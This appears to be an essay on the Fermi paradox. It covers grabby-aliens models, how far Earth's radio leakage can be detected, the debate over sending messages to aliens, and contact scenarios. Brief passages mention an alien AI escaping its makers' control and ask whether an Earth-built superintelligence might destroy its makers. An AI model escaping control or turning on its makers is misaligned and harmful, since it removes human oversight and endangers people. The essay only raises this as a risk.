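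Sandberg and colleagues also point out that explanations based on alien behaviour have to apply to almost every civilisation. If 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the rest could still fill the galaxy. Likewise, if the galaxy held 10,000 civilisations and 99 percent of them had no interest in us, the other 100 might still be interested.

### Perhaps they have not arrived

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reach a different conclusion from the same silence in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. In their model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop only when they meet one another. Other civilisations are quiet because they stay small, die out or leave no visible trace.

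The argument for grabby civilisations begins with how early we seem to have appeared. If life must pass through n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance of completing them all within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With six steps, the middle estimate in the paper, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1 percent of advanced life to appear.

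Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early, because a new civilisation can only develop in unoccupied space before they fill the universe. A rival explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that nearly all such planets would have to be uninhabitable for this to work, and that life might develop in many ways other than it did on Earth.

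"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quiet" estimates that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants spread into space, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

According to the model, we don't see these civilisations because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90 percent of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its first light would reach us after a billion years and its ships only 111 million years later. Few observers would live in that interval. Most would live before it and see nothing, because no new observers would evolve on a planet once the aliens had taken it. The selection effect therefore applies to what we see in the sky as well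 as to our survival.

An expanding civilisation might leave Earth alone while using everything around it, but we would then see its work in every direction. Because our sky looks ordinary, Hanson and colleagues infer that we are not inside a region controlled by such a civilisation. They assume, rather than show, that the zoo hypothesis is false.

That leaves quiet civilisations, which are rare in the model if they often turn into grabby ones. At the middle estimate, we should expect one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 of them for every grabby one. We should expect one to be active now only if the ratio exceeds ten million, assuming each lasts a million years. For machines that survived for billions of years, the ratio needed would be closer to 10,000. If one quiet civilisation in a hundred eventually became grabby, we should expect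 fewer than 0.01 others in the history of the galaxy. On these figures, old machine minds that know about us and don't care are unlikely to be nearby.

But the self-indication assumption works against this conclusion. It favours universes that contain more civilisations like ours, so, as Hanson and colleagues note, it favours a higher ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones. Anyone who uses the assumption to argue that our survival is evidence against hostile neighbours must also accept that the assumption makes quiet neighbours more likely.

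### What searches and newer explanations add

Searches have found no other civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues cite an infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. This is evidence against aliens who use nearly all the energy in a galaxy, but not against those who use much less. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread quietly, whereas the grabby model assumes that expansion is easy to see. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes made by an expanding civilisation could be subtle, in which case they could no longer infer from our empty sky that expansion is fast.

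*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) narrows the choice to the zoo hypothesis "or nothing", much as Kuiper and Morris did. If technological civilisations have been common in the galaxy's history, it is odd that none has obviously interfered with life on Earth in billions of years. This is a strong argument against a galaxy full of civilisations that expand carelessly, but a weaker one against civilisations that stay at home, since they would have left Earth alone without any policy of hiding.

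Two other papers offer less dramatic explanations. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) assumes that the most mundane physically possible explanation is the most likely. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) varies eight factors and looks for combinations that make the chance of contact 5 percent or less. In many of these, life takes more than a billion years to emerge and become intelligent, or civilisations have a short space age. The combinations do not form distinct groups, so several partial explanations together may be enough to account for the lack of contact.

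Other writers say that advanced machines exist, or have existed, but had no reason to spread. *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (Williams, 2023) describes a study by the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom, who expects a highly advanced AI to gain less and less from each additional resource. He also thinks it would be unlikely to contact a less advanced species unless doing so took little effort or benefited both. Vallstrom compares this to an old society that did nothing to help the dinosaurs. His explanation is the closest of these to Schneider's, but it works only if it applies to nearly every such AI, and it would not apply to one with an open-ended goal.

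In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) suggests that falling birth rates eventually end civilisations and that their machines then stop working. He infers that machines never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the galaxy. But a machine could pursue a goal without consciousness, and the galaxy may look empty because nobody built such machines.

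### Who could know about us?

Aliens who don't know we exist can't have decided to ignore us. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculated how far away a civilisation with our technology could detect us. The calculation included some telescopes that are still being built or planned.

| Signal from Earth | Greatest distance, in light-years | Assumed observation |
|---|---|---|
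| Planetary radar | 12,000 | Large radio array, one hour |
| Transmissions to spacecraft from NASA's Deep Space Network | 65 | Large radio array, one hour |
| Lasers aimed at spacecraft | 5.9 | Large optical telescope, ten hours |
| Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel | 5.7 | Planned space telescope, 300 hours |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 | Large radio array, one hour |
| City lights | 0.036 | Planned space telescope, 300 hours |

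The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.25 light-years away, and observers there with our equipment would not quite be able to detect our phone networks. They could detect planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids and planets, from much farther away. But it is sent in short bursts and narrow beams, so observers would have to be in a beam's path.

Our strongest signals have not gone far yet either. Radar pulses from the 1960s are now about 60 light-years away. Korhonen estimates that neighbouring civilisations would be about 200 light-years apart even if there were a million of them in the galaxy. Our first radio broadcasts would therefore not have reached most of them yet, so we could not infer from their silence what they thought of us.

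But they might know about life on Earth. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and a good telescope could detect it in the light that Earth reflects. Aliens who wanted to destroy all life, or to settle every living planet, have therefore had far longer to act than aliens who object only to civilisations that use radio. The absence of the first group is better evidence, though the selection effect applies to it too.

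The same limits affect our own searches. Sheikh and colleagues note that many searches can detect only transmitters far more powerful than any humans have built. A civilisation much like ours could therefore exist nearby without our knowing.

### Is it too late to hide?

These distances matter in the dispute over whether to send deliberate messages. Supporters often argue that we have already revealed ourselves. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* points to powerful American and Russian military radars that have run day and night since the 1960s. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), Shostak and Alexander Zaitsev, another supporter of sending messages, believe that any civilisation somewhat more capable than ours could pick up our leaked signals. Zaitsev concludes that hiding is impossible. Their opponents reply that nobody could detect the leakage.

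Distant civilisations could detect our radio leakage, but any particular one could easily miss it. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, assumed that the watchers had a one-square-kilometre receiver. Such watchers could detect the steady part of a television signal from about 50 light-years away, a military radar from 60,000 and the Arecibo planetary radar from 200,000. But Arecibo transmitted only about 2 percent of the time, and its beam covered about a hundred-millionth of the sky.

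We can't call back the signals that have already left, but sending more messages could still add risk. Haqq-Misra and colleagues found that the messages sent so far were much harder to detect than our leakage, partly because they were so brief. An effective campaign would have to transmit for hundreds or thousands of years. Supporters face a difficulty because a message worth sending would have to make us easier to find. One that aliens are no more likely to notice than our radar would add little danger, but also little hope of a reply.

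*Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) treats leakage as a risk on top of that from deliberate messages, not as an excuse for sending them, and calls for international debate. This seems the better view, since leakage alone is still safer than leakage plus deliberate messages.

Whether being found would be good or bad is much harder to judge. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted possible encounters by their effect on us:

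- Contact could help us if we merely learned that aliens exist, if they shared knowledge, or if we defeated an attack and studied their technology.
- It could make little difference if they stayed hidden, or if their signals contained nothing we could use.
- They could harm us on purpose, for selfish reasons or because they thought it better for the galaxy as a whole.
- They could harm us by accident, through a disease, a harmful message or an AI that had escaped their control.

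The harmful scenarios outnumber the others, but Baum and colleagues warn that this does not make harm more likely, and they assign no probabilities. In one of their less familiar scenarios, even aliens who value every civilisation equally might destroy us to protect the others if they saw us expanding fast and ruining our environment.

They also find the silence somewhat reassuring. If civilisations could keep growing exponentially, we would probably have seen one by now, so those that remain may live sustainably and have little need for our resources. Hanson and colleagues take the silence as a sign that expanding civilisations spread quickly and have not reached us. We can't tell from the silence which explanation is right, because both predict it.

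Baum and colleagues recommend that messages to extraterrestrials start with simple mathematics and leave out human biology, which a hostile reader could use to design a weapon. They also advise humanity not to look like a rapidly expanding civilisation. Leaving out biology is easy and loses little. The advice about expansion is a weak reason to change how we live, because it is so unlikely that anyone is watching, though there are better reasons to cut greenhouse gases.

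*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) calls whether contact would bring net benefit or harm "fundamentally undecidable". Aliens would face the same problem. If most of them were cautious and decided to listen but not transmit, the galaxy could be full of curious civilisations that never hear from one another. Their silence would not mean that they were indifferent to us.

### A superintelligence that starts here

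Almost every explanation of the silence depends on distance or ignorance, and neither would protect us from a superintelligence built on Earth.

Our survival so far also doesn't show that advanced systems with very different goals would be harmless, because nobody has built one.

The lack of visible expansion by superintelligences is weak evidence about whether they tend to destroy their makers. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, there may have been no other civilisations to build them, and in Hanson and colleagues' model the expanding civilisations have not reached us yet. Even a clear sign of expansion would not show how such a machine had treated its makers, because it could have expanded whether or not it spared them.
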